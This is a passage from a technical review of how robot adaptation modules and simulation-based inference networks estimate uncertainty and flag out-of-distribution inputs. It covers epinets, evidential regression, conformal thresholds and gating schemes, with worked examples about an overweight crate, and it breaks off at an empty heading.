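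$$\phi_{\text{epi}} = \xi\,\big[(w_a + p_a)\,a + (w_b + p_b)\,b\big]$$

with fixed random weights p_a = 0.5 and p_b = 0.4 and trainable weights w_a and w_b that start at zero. Since ξ has a variance of 1, the variance of the output is the square of the bracket.

Every training example has b = 0, so this variance is (w_a + 0.5)²a² during training, and training reduces it to zero by moving w_a to −0.5. The weight w_b is multiplied by b, so its gradient is always zero and it keeps its initial value. After training, the variance is 0.16b² for any a.

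| Crate | a (kg) | b (kg) | Variance before training (kg²) | Variance after training (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg, centred | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 kg, off-centre | 2 | 2 | 3.24 | 0.64 |
| 9 kg, centred | 9 | 0 | 20.25 | 0 |
| 9 kg, off-centre | 9 | 2 | 28.09 | 0.64 |

The head flags both off-centre crates because b never varied in training. It gives the centred 9 kg crate the same variance as the centred 2 kg crate. The training range makes no difference here, and a single example with a = 1 would have cancelled the variance along the whole a axis.

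An exact Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with readings spread like those in the earlier payload example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, and each slope has a prior standard deviation of 0.4. The variance is then 0.64 kg² at b = 2 but only about 0.008 kg² at a = 9. Osband and colleagues prove that a linear epinet trained with shifted targets and suitable weight decay matches such a calculation as the number of random dimensions grows. The low variance at 9 kg therefore comes from wrongly assuming that the payload's effect is linear, not from approximation error. If the effect were linear, 1,000 light crates would be enough to predict it accurately at 9 kg.

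Incomplete training can help detection a little. If w_a stops at −0.49, the remaining variance is 0.0001a², which is nine times as large at 9 kg as at 3 kg. A threshold based on familiar crates could detect this increase if nothing else varied. In a real module, other uncancelled variation, such as between phases of a step, raises the variance on familiar histories and could easily hide the increase.

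### Noise, training time and curvature

The b direction is also less safe than the table suggests, because simulators usually add sensor noise. In the first version of GRAM, each joint-angle reading has random noise of up to 0.01 radians in either direction. If b has noise with variance s instead of being exactly zero, every step of plain gradient descent with learning rate λ multiplies the surviving weight by 1 − 2λs:

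$$w_b + p_b \;\leftarrow\; (1 - 2\lambda s)\,(w_b + p_b)$$

GRAM's settings give 5,000 updates of 20 gradient steps each, or 100,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.001. After these steps, 67% of the original variance along b remains if s = 0.001, and 2% remains if s = 0.01. Training ten times as long would reduce the first figure to 2% as well. GRAM actually uses Adam, an optimiser that takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients, so the cancellation could be faster than this. The variance along a rarely used direction therefore depends on how long the module trains, and longer training can make the detector worse while improving the estimates on familiar crates.

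Nonlinear networks can do better than the linear example along the a axis. The variance there depends on how much the prior curves beyond the data, as it does with random prior functions in an ensemble. Suppose the trainable part continues in a straight line above 3 kg while the prior curves away from it by k(a − 3)². With k = 0.05, the gap at 9 kg is 1.8 kg and the variance is 3.24 kg². With k = 0.005, the variance at the same mass is 0.03 kg². At 4 kg, even the larger k gives a variance of only 0.0025 kg².

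GRAM's prior may not curve much. Its first layer has 16 units and about 800 inputs, which include the history, the base network's 128 features and ξ. With the starting weights that Osband and colleagues use for their epinets, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If one input moves by one standard deviation, the sum entering each unit moves by about 0.05, which is a small step along a smooth activation function. If all 672 history values move by one standard deviation with unrelated signs, the sum typically moves by about 1.3. The head should therefore respond more to a fault that changes the whole gait than to one that changes a single reading.

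An engineer can make the prior larger, but Osband and colleagues found that scaling it too far up or down made the epinet's predictions worse on small synthetic problems. On images, performance fell quickly when the prior became too large. The researchers tuned the scale on problems with known answers, but nobody has labelled examples of every condition a robot might meet.

### Stopped gradients and the raw history

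The epinet receives the base network's last-layer features with gradients stopped, so training treats these features as fixed numbers when it adjusts the epinet. Osband and colleagues report that stopping the gradients more reliably produced models that worked well on new data. A plausible reason is that the loss penalizes the head's variance, so without the stop, gradient descent could reduce the penalty by changing the base network, for example by making its features for different histories more alike.

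Stopping the gradient prevents the epinet from causing feature collapse, but the base network's own regression loss can still cause it. Suppose the network's features encode a and leave out b, which was useless in training. An epinet that received only those features would give the off-centre crate zero variance.

GRAM avoids this by also giving the epinet the raw history. The prior then responds to b directly, even if the base network ignores it. The raw history doesn't help with the centred 9 kg crate, because the trainable part also receives the history and can cancel the prior along a.

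Osband and colleagues used a different design for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The trainable part received only the features of a pre-trained network. The prior had one component with the same layers as the trainable part, plus a set of small random networks that read the image itself. The trainable part cannot copy these small networks because it never receives the image itself, which largely rules out the solution with zero variance everywhere. But it probably can't fully cancel them on familiar inputs either, which would raise the threshold for an alarm.

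Epinets had strong results on ImageNet, but on a different kind of test. It scored joint predictions, in which a model assigns probabilities to several labels at once. Suppose a drawing looks equally like a rabbit and a duck. If people disagree about it, one person's label barely helps predict the next person's. If everybody would give the same label and the model merely lacks the data to know which, the first label determines the second. An epinet can represent this difference because one value of ξ can stand for "rabbit" and another for "duck". On this test, it beat an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of them. Its ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

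The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so this result does not show that the variance rises on unfamiliar inputs. The epinets also used 1,000 draws, while GRAM uses eight. Even ten draws improved the epinets' joint predictions, and more draws improved them further. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) tests the same models on shifted data and again averages over 1,000 draws.

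### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, dispensed with random draws. For each quantity it estimates, their network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, in a single pass. These describe a belief about a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta)$$

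with ν and β positive and α above 1. The estimate is γ. The belief then gives two variances:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad \underbrace{\text{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The number ν acts like a count of observations. When ν = 100, the estimated mean is treated as if it came from 100 examples of this input, so its uncertainty is low even if individual values scatter. An adaptation module with an eight-number latent would need 32 outputs, four per latent number, which adds almost no computation.

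The difficulty is that no training example comes with a value of ν. Training sees only the target z, and after averaging over μ and σ² its predicted distribution is a Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution. It has centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale

$$\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\,\alpha}$$

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) made this the centre of their criticism in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*. The likelihood depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so infinitely many pairs fit the data equally well. If α = 2 and β(1 + ν)/ν = 2, for example, all of these outputs predict the same distribution of targets:

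| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The data determine the sum but not how it is divided. The rows remain tied no matter how many examples are added.

Amini and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, |z − γ|(2ν + α) multiplied by a constant, which is meant to reduce the evidence for wrong predictions. The penalty breaks the tie, but in the same direction for every history on which some error remains. Moving up the table lowers ν without changing the likelihood, so the full loss keeps falling as ν approaches zero, and in the limit all of the variance counts as epistemic. The variance for a history that fits both 3 and 5 kg would then be attributed to a lack of data, even after a million examples. In practice, training stops before this limit, so the reported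 split depends partly on the optimiser and the length of training.

The objection applies to more than this formula. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that minimising a loss on observed targets does not train a network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that, for a wide class of evidential methods, the estimated epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data.

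An evidential score could still be useful for detecting novel inputs if it is higher on them, even if it doesn't measure uncertainty. Shen and colleagues partly agree, since they suggest that evidential methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as measures of uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues call the regression method a heuristic, which doesn't rule out that it works in practice. A robotics engineer therefore has to test the score on held-out contexts and cannot rely on the meaning of ν, because on a 9 kg crate all four outputs are extrapolations and no term in the loss makes ν small there.

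The data do determine the sum of the two variances, so an engineer could use that instead. However, the sum is the predicted spread of the targets, which a simpler variance head also outputs.

### Why a variance head matches the training error

The loss of a variance head has a simple minimum. Consider all training histories that are so alike that the network must give them the same output. Write s for the predicted variance of one latent entry and e = z − μ for the error of its estimate. The average loss over this group is

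$$\ell(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log s + \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}{2s}, \qquad \ell'(s) = \frac{1}{2s} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}{2s^2}$$

The derivative is negative for s below E[e²], zero at E[e²], and positive above it, so the best predicted variance is the average squared error. For the history that fits crates of 3 and 5 kg, the loss is lowest at s = 1, where it equals 0.5. It is 1.31 at s = 0.25 and 0.82 at s = 4.

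The whole training loss is an average of such terms, weighted by how often each history occurs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \int p_{\text{train}}(h)\,\ell_h\big(s(h)\big)\,dh$$

Where p_train(h) is zero, s(h) has no effect on the loss, so the head could output 0.001 kg² or 1,000 kg² for the 9 kg crate without changing it.

Outside the training range, the head's output depends on how it extrapolates, and the trend at the edge of that range would lead it to predict too little variance. In the payload example, the ideal variance falls from 0.25 kg² at a reading of 1 kg to 0.09 kg² at 3 kg and 0.03 kg² at 4 kg, because the belief narrows against the top of the range. Networks usually predict log s to keep the variance positive. If the logarithm continues in a straight line from its values at 3 and 4 kg, the predicted standard deviation at 9 kg is about 9 grams. Kang and colleagues found that predicted variance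 rose on unfamiliar images, so this isn't inevitable, but for the variance to rise here, the head would have to reverse the trend outside its training data.

The loss also affects how the module learns its estimate μ. The gradient with respect to μ is (μ − z)/s, where s is the predicted variance, so an error on a history with s = 1 produces a gradient one hundredth as large as an equal error with s = 0.01. If the head predicts a large variance early in training for histories with large initial errors, the module may be slow to reduce those errors, which then seem to justify the large variance.

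### Training on corrupted examples

Training a variance head on examples of unfamiliar inputs can give it some information about them. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Unitree Go2 that uses a depth camera to cross gaps and climb platforms. The hidden condition is the shape of the terrain. In simulation, a teacher policy compresses an exact elevation map into a latent, which the student estimates from two recent depth images and the robot's movement. A separate head predicts the log-variance of each latent entry, with gradients stopped at its inputs as in the epinet.

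During the student's training, the simulator injects bursts of corrupted depth images: blocked frames, large rectangular patches and random noise. Wang and colleagues expect the predicted variance to rise on these images because a larger variance reduces the penalty for error. They describe the variance as a proxy for the camera's epistemic unreliability.

Corrupted training images raise the predicted variance only if the target remains hard to predict, because the optimal variance equals the expected squared error. During a corrupted burst, the training procedure also replaces the teacher's terrain latent with zeros, so that the student learns to walk without vision. If the network can recognise a corrupted image, it can predict those zeros almost perfectly, and its squared error and optimal variance are then both close to zero. PROOF does not depend on the variance alone, since it trains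 a separate gate directly on labels for corrupted and clean images.

The variance also rose when nothing was wrong with the camera. As the robot jumped over a gap, the edges left the camera's view and the predicted log-variance climbed sharply, then fell after landing. A head trained on squared error should behave this way, because the terrain latent is harder to infer in mid-air. A high value can therefore indicate either a bad image or an ordinary jump.

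To make a variance head respond to corruption, an engineer could corrupt the training inputs but keep the true latents as targets. In the payload example, if a scrambled history revealed nothing about the crate, the best estimate would be 1 kg and the best variance would be 1.33 kg², the variance of all the training payloads. The head would learn to output that variance for scrambled histories.

It would not necessarily do so for the 9 kg crate, whose history isn't scrambled. The robot takes ordinary steps with its legs a little lower than usual, which looks more like a 3 kg crate than like noise. Adding simulated 9 kg crates with their true latents would fix the estimate, but only by making 9 kg part of the training range. Corrupted examples are more useful for a camera, because an engineer can list many of the likely faults in advance and draw them onto an image.

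## Turning a variance into an alarm

To use a variance as an alarm, an engineer must choose a limit and decide what the robot should do when a history's variance exceeds it. Engineers usually set the limit by computing the variance on familiar histories that the module did not train on, and choosing a value that only a small share of them exceed. This procedure has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee covers only false alarms and rests on an assumption that a walking robot's data violate.

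### Ranking familiar scores

Statisticians call the method conformal prediction. It works with any score, including every variance described so far. Sort n held-out scores from familiar histories in increasing order, and set the threshold t to the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)\times \text{coverage} \rceil$$

where coverage is the share of familiar histories that should pass without a flag, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and a coverage of 0.90, k is 900, so t is the 900th smallest score.

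Now let the robot produce one more familiar history. The guarantee requires the 1,000 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and it exceeds the 900th old score only if it ranks 901st or higher. In general,

$$P\big(v(h_{\text{new}}) > t \mid \text{in-distribution}\big) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; 1 - \text{coverage}$$

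which is 10% here. The scores need not follow a bell curve, and the network need not be any good.

The "+1" matters when there are few scores. The plain 0.90 quantile of 20 scores is the 18th, which gives a false alarm rate of 3/21, or 14%. The formula gives the 19th and a rate of 2/21, just under 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on a failure detector for robots, uses the plain quantile, so it treats its error level as approximate. With fewer than nine scores, the position for 90% coverage is past the end of the list. Yu and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in that case, so the detector never flags anything.

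None of this involves OOD histories, so the guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate. A detector that drew a random number instead of using the history would satisfy it, and would flag 10% of familiar crates and 10% of 9 kg crates. An ensemble whose members agree as closely on the 9 kg crate as on familiar ones can do worse and miss the heavy crate every time. Yu and colleagues likewise note that their own thresholds alone guarantee neither detection nor physical safety.

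### Why time steps are not exchangeable

GRAM's module reads a 16-step history 50 times a second, so consecutive histories share 15 steps and have nearly the same variance. Shuffling the scores from a walk would destroy this pattern, so not every order is equally likely. Also, 999 consecutive scores cover only 20 seconds of walking, with one crate on one floor. If that crate weighed 1 kg, the threshold would suit 1 kg crates, and scores for a familiar 3 kg crate might exceed it at every step.

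Dependence does little harm if it fades quickly over time. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) proves that the guarantee then holds with a small loss of coverage. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites a result that puts this loss on the order of √(t_mix/n), where t_mix is the number of steps before the series is nearly independent of its earlier state. If that took one second of walking, or 50 steps of the series, the loss with 999 scores would be around 0.22, which is too large to be useful with a target of 0.10. A million scores would bring it down to 0.007. But a robot's payload doesn't change during a walk, so the dependence it creates between scores never fades. The scores therefore have to come from many separate runs, however long each one is. Dependence also affects how far the measured coverage strays from its target. *Conformal Coverage for Time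 Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows that under very strong dependence these deviations may not follow a bell curve.

One remedy is to take a single random time step from each of n independent runs. This restores the guarantee for a random step of a new run, but not for the run as a whole. With a false alarm rate of 10% per step, as few as 10% of familiar runs could have false alarms, if all the alarms fall in the same runs. But if the steps were independent, 99.5% of runs would have a false alarm within the first second.

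An engineer can limit false alarms per run by calibrating the threshold on the highest score from each run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) both do this, and the resulting guarantee limits the chance of any false alarm during a new run. The highest of a thousand scores is usually well above a typical one, so the threshold rises and the detection rate falls.

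Even whole runs stop being exchangeable when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a two-armed robot in this way and lists hardware wear, sensor drift and operator behaviour among the causes. An adaptation module calibrated in simulation has this problem from its first step on hardware.

### SODA-MPC's switch

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2025) uses a conformal threshold to switch between two planners for a simulated car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road. Ten small networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14, and the score is the variance of the ten predictions along the direction in which they differ most. The system, SODA-MPC, builds on model predictive control, in which a planner repeatedly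 computes the best path over the next few seconds and follows only the start.

Contreras and colleagues calibrated on one random step from each of 100 pedestrian walks and set the threshold at the 97th-lowest score, which gives an expected false alarm rate of 4/101 (4.0%). The remaining steps of those walks went into the training data, so each calibration history had near-copies there. A new pedestrian's histories would have none, so the threshold could be too low. This had no obvious effect in the test, where 12 of 270 checks (4.4%) were false alarms.

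A difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The 4.0% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and the rate for any one set follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. With 100 scores and k = 97, the standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points. With 999 scores and k = 900, the mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 0.9 points.

A second test, which used a larger prediction network and recorded city traffic, showed the difference between false-alarm rates per step and per run. The rate was again set to about 4% per step, but the detector flagged 869 of 6,230 ordinary trajectories (13.9%) at least once.

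After an alarm, the car's planner stops using the networks. It assumes only that the pedestrian cannot run faster than 4.5 m/s, and keeps the car out of every place the pedestrian could reach. After 1.6 seconds, the radius of this area equals the width of the 7.2 m road, so the car will often have to slow down or wait. A false alarm therefore delays the car but does not make it less safe. The system checks the score again about every 0.2 seconds and returns to the ordinary planner as soon as the score drops below the threshold.

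These interruptions seem to hinder the car only slightly. With ordinary pedestrians, it got past in 60% of runs, compared with 70% without the detector. A car that always used the cautious planner consistently failed to reach its goal.

### GRAM's gate

GRAM has no separate planner to switch to. It uses one policy throughout and changes the latent that the policy receives. Queeney and colleagues blend the mean estimate with a fixed robust latent:

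$$\hat z = (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{rob}} + \alpha\,\hat\mu(h), \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,\max(v(h)-\delta,\,0)\big)$$

Here v(h) is the total variance from the epinet. The robust latent z_rob is a vector of eight zeros, so the formula multiplies the estimate by α.

During reinforcement learning, some of the simulated robots receive the true latent. The others receive zeros, and an adversary pushes them 5% of the time. The adversary is a second policy that learns to push in whatever direction lowers the robot's reward most. The walking policy thus learns to respond to a zero latent with a gait that withstands pushes. This gait is probably somewhat conservative, because a separate policy that Queeney and colleagues trained only for robustness walked with a wide, conservative gait on the physical robot.

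The constants δ and β come from the variances of held-out histories in the training contexts. Queeney and colleagues set δ to the 0.90 quantile and choose β so that α is 0.01 at the 0.99 quantile, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 100}{q_{0.99} - q_{0.90}}$$

Suppose the two quantiles are 0.02 and 0.05. Then β is 4.605/0.03, or about 153.5, and a variance of 0.03 gives α = exp(−153.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.22.

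| Variance | α | Latent given to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 or less | 1.00 | the full estimate |
| 0.025 | 0.46 | 46% of the estimate |
| 0.030 | 0.22 | 22% of the estimate |
| 0.040 | 0.05 | 5% of the estimate |
| 0.050 | 0.01 | almost exactly the robust latent |

If another module's variances were all a hundred times as large, β would be a hundred times smaller and α would be the same, so the gate doesn't depend on the scale of the latent. But it can catch an error only if the variance rises. If the 9 kg crate produces a variance of 0.015, α is 1 and the policy uses the wrong estimate in full.

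The threshold δ is set so that a tenth of familiar steps exceed it, which at 50 decisions a second is about five steps a second on average. An abrupt switch at δ could make the robot change gait several times a second on ordinary ground. With the graded response, a variance just above δ changes the latent only slightly, and α falls below 0.01 on about one familiar step in a hundred.

The gate is still fairly steep. If the familiar variances above δ decay exponentially, β is twice their decay rate, and α averages 1/3 on the steps with those variances. Over all familiar steps, α averages 0.93, compared with 0.90 for an abrupt switch at the same threshold. The main advantage of the graded response is therefore probably that it avoids sudden jumps.

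One drawback of blending is that the policy was never trained with an estimate multiplied by 0.22, because GRAM applies the gate only after training. The shortened latent might also resemble the latent of another familiar context, and the policy would then walk as if it were in that context. In simulation, a variant that switched between two separate policies did worse than GRAM in unfamiliar conditions, but the policies also differed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of blending.

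### PROOF's learned gate

Wang and colleagues chose an abrupt switch because of this concern about partial latents. During training, their teacher policy receives either the full terrain latent or zeros. The student's gate therefore multiplies its terrain estimate by either 1 or 0.

This gate is a small trained network rather than a cutoff set at a quantile of scores on familiar inputs. The network reads the predicted log-variances, the terrain estimate and an encoding of the robot's movement, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It is trained to output 1 for clean depth images and 0 for corrupted ones, and it can learn how much weight to give the variance.

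The gate uses two thresholds, an arrangement known as hysteresis, to avoid flickering between open and closed. An open gate closes when the score falls below 0.5, but a closed gate reopens only when the score reaches 0.8. If the scores are 0.90, 0.60, 0.45, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.85, the gate closes at the third score and reopens at the sixth. A single threshold of 0.5 would have reopened it at the fourth. The drawback is that the robot walks without vision for slightly longer than necessary.

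The gate is trained on labelled examples, so a fixed threshold may not suit new kinds of corruption. Wang and colleagues tested the score in simulation with a single threshold of 0.5. The gate detected 96.9% of steps with the kinds of corruption used in training, but only 76.0% of those with stripes and reflection-like ellipses, which were not used in training. False alarm rates were 0.3 to 0.4%.

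The lower figure is due in large part to the threshold, because the AUC on the unseen patterns was still 0.995. AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, so only 0.005 of the total area lay above the curve. If the detection rate were below 90% at a false alarm rate of 5%, the area above the curve would be more than 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Some other threshold would therefore have caught at least 90% of the unseen corruptions at a false alarm rate of 5%. An engineer could find that threshold by applying the conformal procedure to clean images.

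### What a false alarm costs

| System | Alarm rule | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA-MPC | Ensemble variance above a conformal threshold | Avoid everywhere the pedestrian could reach | The car slows or waits |
| GRAM | Epinet variance above the 0.90 quantile, graded | Shrink the latent towards the robust one | Probably a briefly more conservative gait |
| PROOF | Learned score below 0.5, until it reaches 0.8 | Remove the terrain estimate and walk by feel | Loss of vision, which matters most at a gap |

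A 10% false alarm rate is acceptable in GRAM because each false alarm does little harm. At the same rate, SODA-MPC's car would switch to its cautious planner about once every two seconds on average, even around ordinary pedestrians.

For PROOF, the harm from a false alarm depends on the terrain. The teacher trains without vision on rough ground, slopes and stairs, but never on gaps or high platforms. After a false alarm on a slope, the robot can still use a gait it has practised. Just before a jump, a false alarm removes the position of the edge, and the robot has not been trained to jump without it. At 50 control steps a second, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% means an average of one false alarm every five seconds, though they probably come in clusters.

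A correct alarm helps only if the fallback can handle the new situation. SODA-MPC's cautious planner has the firmest basis because its collision avoidance relies on a limit on pedestrian speed, not on a network. GRAM's robust gait is trained against pushes, and Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in extreme conditions that this training doesn't represent. The training pushes are short and act forwards and sideways, so they differ from the constant downward load of a 9 kg crate.

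## Benchmark tests with known answers

Scientists in many fields have the same problem as the engineer with the overweight crate, but they can check the answer more often. A model of an epidemic, for example, has hidden parameters such as the infection rate. To estimate them by simulation-based inference, researchers run the model thousands of times with different parameters and train a network to recover the parameters from the simulated case counts. These networks closely resemble adaptation modules, but most output a probability distribution instead of a single estimate. Researchers can give such a network data that its simulator could not have produced, and compare its output with the true parameters or with the exact result of Bayes' rule.

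### Too much confidence with a correct simulator

These networks can be overconfident even when nothing is wrong with the simulator. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured this by coverage, which is how often the true value falls in the smallest region of parameter values to which the network assigns 95% probability. If the region contains the true value in only 80% of tests, the network is overconfident.

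The tests covered seven problems, including a queue, a predator-prey model and gravitational waves from colliding black holes, and used between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. Every method tested gave regions that were too small on at least one problem. This fault was usually worse with few simulations, but it could still happen with many.

Averaging the distributions from five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average, though some ensembles were still overconfident. Bootstrapped ensembles did not always improve coverage. Averaging probably helps because distributions centred in different places combine into one that is wider than any of them, so it would help only when the networks disagree.

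Hermans and colleagues point out that a network can have perfect coverage without using its input, by always returning the training distribution. In the payload example, such a network would give a 95% region of −0.9 to 2.9 kg for every crate. That region would contain the true payload in 95% of familiar tests but would never contain 9 kg.

Checking coverage also takes a lot of computation. On the shared problems, testing a method that trains one network for all datasets, as an adaptation module does, took about 200 days of processor time. Testing a method that starts again for each dataset took about 2,800 days.

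### Data from outside the simulator

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) ran the corresponding tests with a wrong simulator. In their simplest example, the simulator draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The network infers the mean from the average and standard deviation of those numbers. The researchers then added extra noise to the test data.

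With noise of standard deviation 2, the numbers have a total standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. In training, the standard deviation given to the networks had almost always been between 0.8 and 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.07, so the new value is about 17 standard errors away. It carries no information about the mean, so the exact posterior does not depend on it. The networks had no training data near 2.24 from which to learn this, and their posteriors became unusable. Two of the three methods gave posteriors that did not overlap at all. Networks retrained from other random starts always lost a similar amount of accuracy, but the direction of the error was unpredictable.

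The main experiments used several models with computable posteriors, 50 datasets per model and five levels of misfit. As the misfit grew, single networks generally became more overconfident and differed more from each other. Ensembles helped in most settings, but not reliably. In the simple example, the ensemble's regions were not always more conservative than those of an average single network.

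One of these models describes a financial market as a time series of 100 steps. The researchers amplified 16 consecutive steps to imitate a sudden shock, much like a forklift bumping a walking robot. Single networks and ensembles both performed much worse, and no method was satisfactory at every level.

A much older method did surprisingly well on some of the other tasks. It runs 100,000 simulations, keeps the 1,000 whose output is closest to the observed data, and uses the distribution of their parameters as its estimate. Its estimates were cautious at every level of misfit in the simple example, but overconfident on the market data. It probably does well because it never extrapolates. Given a reading of 9 kg, for example, it would return payloads near the top of the training range.

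That answer would be 6 kg too low, but it could score well in this benchmark because Cannon and colleagues measured how much of the exact posterior the estimated region contained. The exact posterior can also be overconfident, and the benchmark leaves out that error and measures only the error the networks add. In the simple example, the exact posterior's standard deviation is 0.1 at every noise level, but with added noise of 2 the average of the data typically differs from the true mean by 0.22. The posterior's 95% region then contains the true mean only 62% of the time.

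*Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) makes the same distinction. Exact inference with a wrong model still settles on an interpretable answer, the least bad one the model permits. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for inference with neural networks, a trained network can drift away from that answer towards one that reflects its training data and architecture.

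In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured the drift on a model of human reaction times. They replaced 10% of the responses with very fast guesses, very slow responses or both, and compared the network's posterior with one from a reliable sampling method. The error below is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are equal.

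| Contamination | Median error of the posterior | Misfit score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

Fast guesses increased the error more than tenfold. Without contamination, the two posteriors matched almost perfectly, so an ordinary test on simulated data would not have revealed the problem.

### Whether a misfit test catches the error

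The last column comes from a detector that Schmitt and colleagues built into the network. The network's first part, the summary network, compresses the data into a short vector, and the second part turns this vector into a posterior. An extra training term pushes the distribution of vectors from familiar data towards a standard bell curve. The detector measures the MMD between the vectors from new data and those from familiar data, without using the posterior.

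In the reaction-time experiment the score rose in the same order as the error. Schmitt and colleagues also tested the detector on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, with the false alarm rate set to 5%. The test data came from simulators that each lacked one part of the training model.

| Part left out | Detection rate, 1 time series | 2 time series | 5 time series |
|---|---|---|---|
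| Public interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| Delays and errors in reporting | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| Carrier stage of the disease | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

The first row is odd, since a second series should make detection easier, and the figures for one or two series are perhaps best treated as approximate. A robot's situation is closer to the first column than to the last, because its many histories from one walk overlap and concern the same crate. Five of them therefore hold much less information than five independent series.

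Schmitt and colleagues ran the detector on the real German case counts for March and April 2020. It raised no alarm, and they concluded that the model was adequate for that period. That conclusion seems too strong for a single series, because the same test fails to detect a missing carrier stage more than a third of the time.

The size of the summary also affects detection. In an experiment on estimating two means, a summary of two numbers was enough for the estimate. With that summary, the detector missed a change in the spread of the data, but the change hardly affected the posterior. With four numbers, the detector caught the change but the posterior error grew, because the extra numbers let the change reach both the detector and the estimate. An engineer could avoid this trade-off by giving the larger summary only to the detector, much as GRAM gives its epinet the raw history.

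Their final experiment most closely resembles the case of a payload outside the training range. A network inferred 20 hidden style features, such as slant, from pictures of handwritten digits. It had trained only on the digits 0 to 4, with half the usual spread of styles. On more extreme styles, its error rose from 0.11 to 0.42, and the misfit score rose from 0.02 to 1.59, which made the change easy to detect.

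A high score did not always mean a large error, though. Among the unseen digits, 9 had the highest score and the smallest error. In a second version, where the network also received the digit's label, extreme styles gave a larger error than the digit 9 (0.90 versus 0.69) but a much lower score (0.17 versus 2.47). Both scores were well above the 0.03 for familiar inputs, so one threshold could flag both, but the score would be a poor guide to how much to trust the estimate.

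Other work confirms that small misfits are hard to catch. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes a method that corrects its estimate only when a misfit score exceeds a threshold set on familiar data, so weaker contamination goes uncorrected. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* found detection harder when the model had many parameters to estimate. This is a concern for a module with 17 hidden conditions, because more estimated values can adjust to absorb a misfit.

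### Whether the networks disagree

Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, tested for misfit by measuring how much the networks in an ensemble disagreed. They trained five networks on 10,000 datasets, each with ten points that share one unknown mean and have noise of standard deviation 0.01. On familiar data, the centres of the five posteriors differed by at most about 0.37 posterior standard deviations. When they added a bump that raised the middle points above the outer ones, the posteriors moved clearly apart.

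This success depended on the networks being imperfect. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01/√10, or 0.0032, so a bump that raises the average of the ten points by 0.02 moves it by about six standard deviations without widening it. Five perfect networks would all output this same wrong posterior. The real networks disagreed because their training data never included this pattern of variation across the ten points, and they had presumably learned different responses to it. If the same fault had raised all ten points equally, they would have looked like an ordinary dataset with a larger mean, and the disagreement would have stayed low.

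Alvey and colleagues warn that all members could converge on the same wrong answer. They compare disagreement on new data with disagreement on familiar data, which they want to be low so that a rise stands out. In a separate example, disagreement on familiar data fell in proportion to the number of simulations until it reached a floor set by random starting weights and other chance effects of training. More simulations therefore help the detector, unless they reduce disagreement on unfamiliar data just as much.

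### Correcting the input

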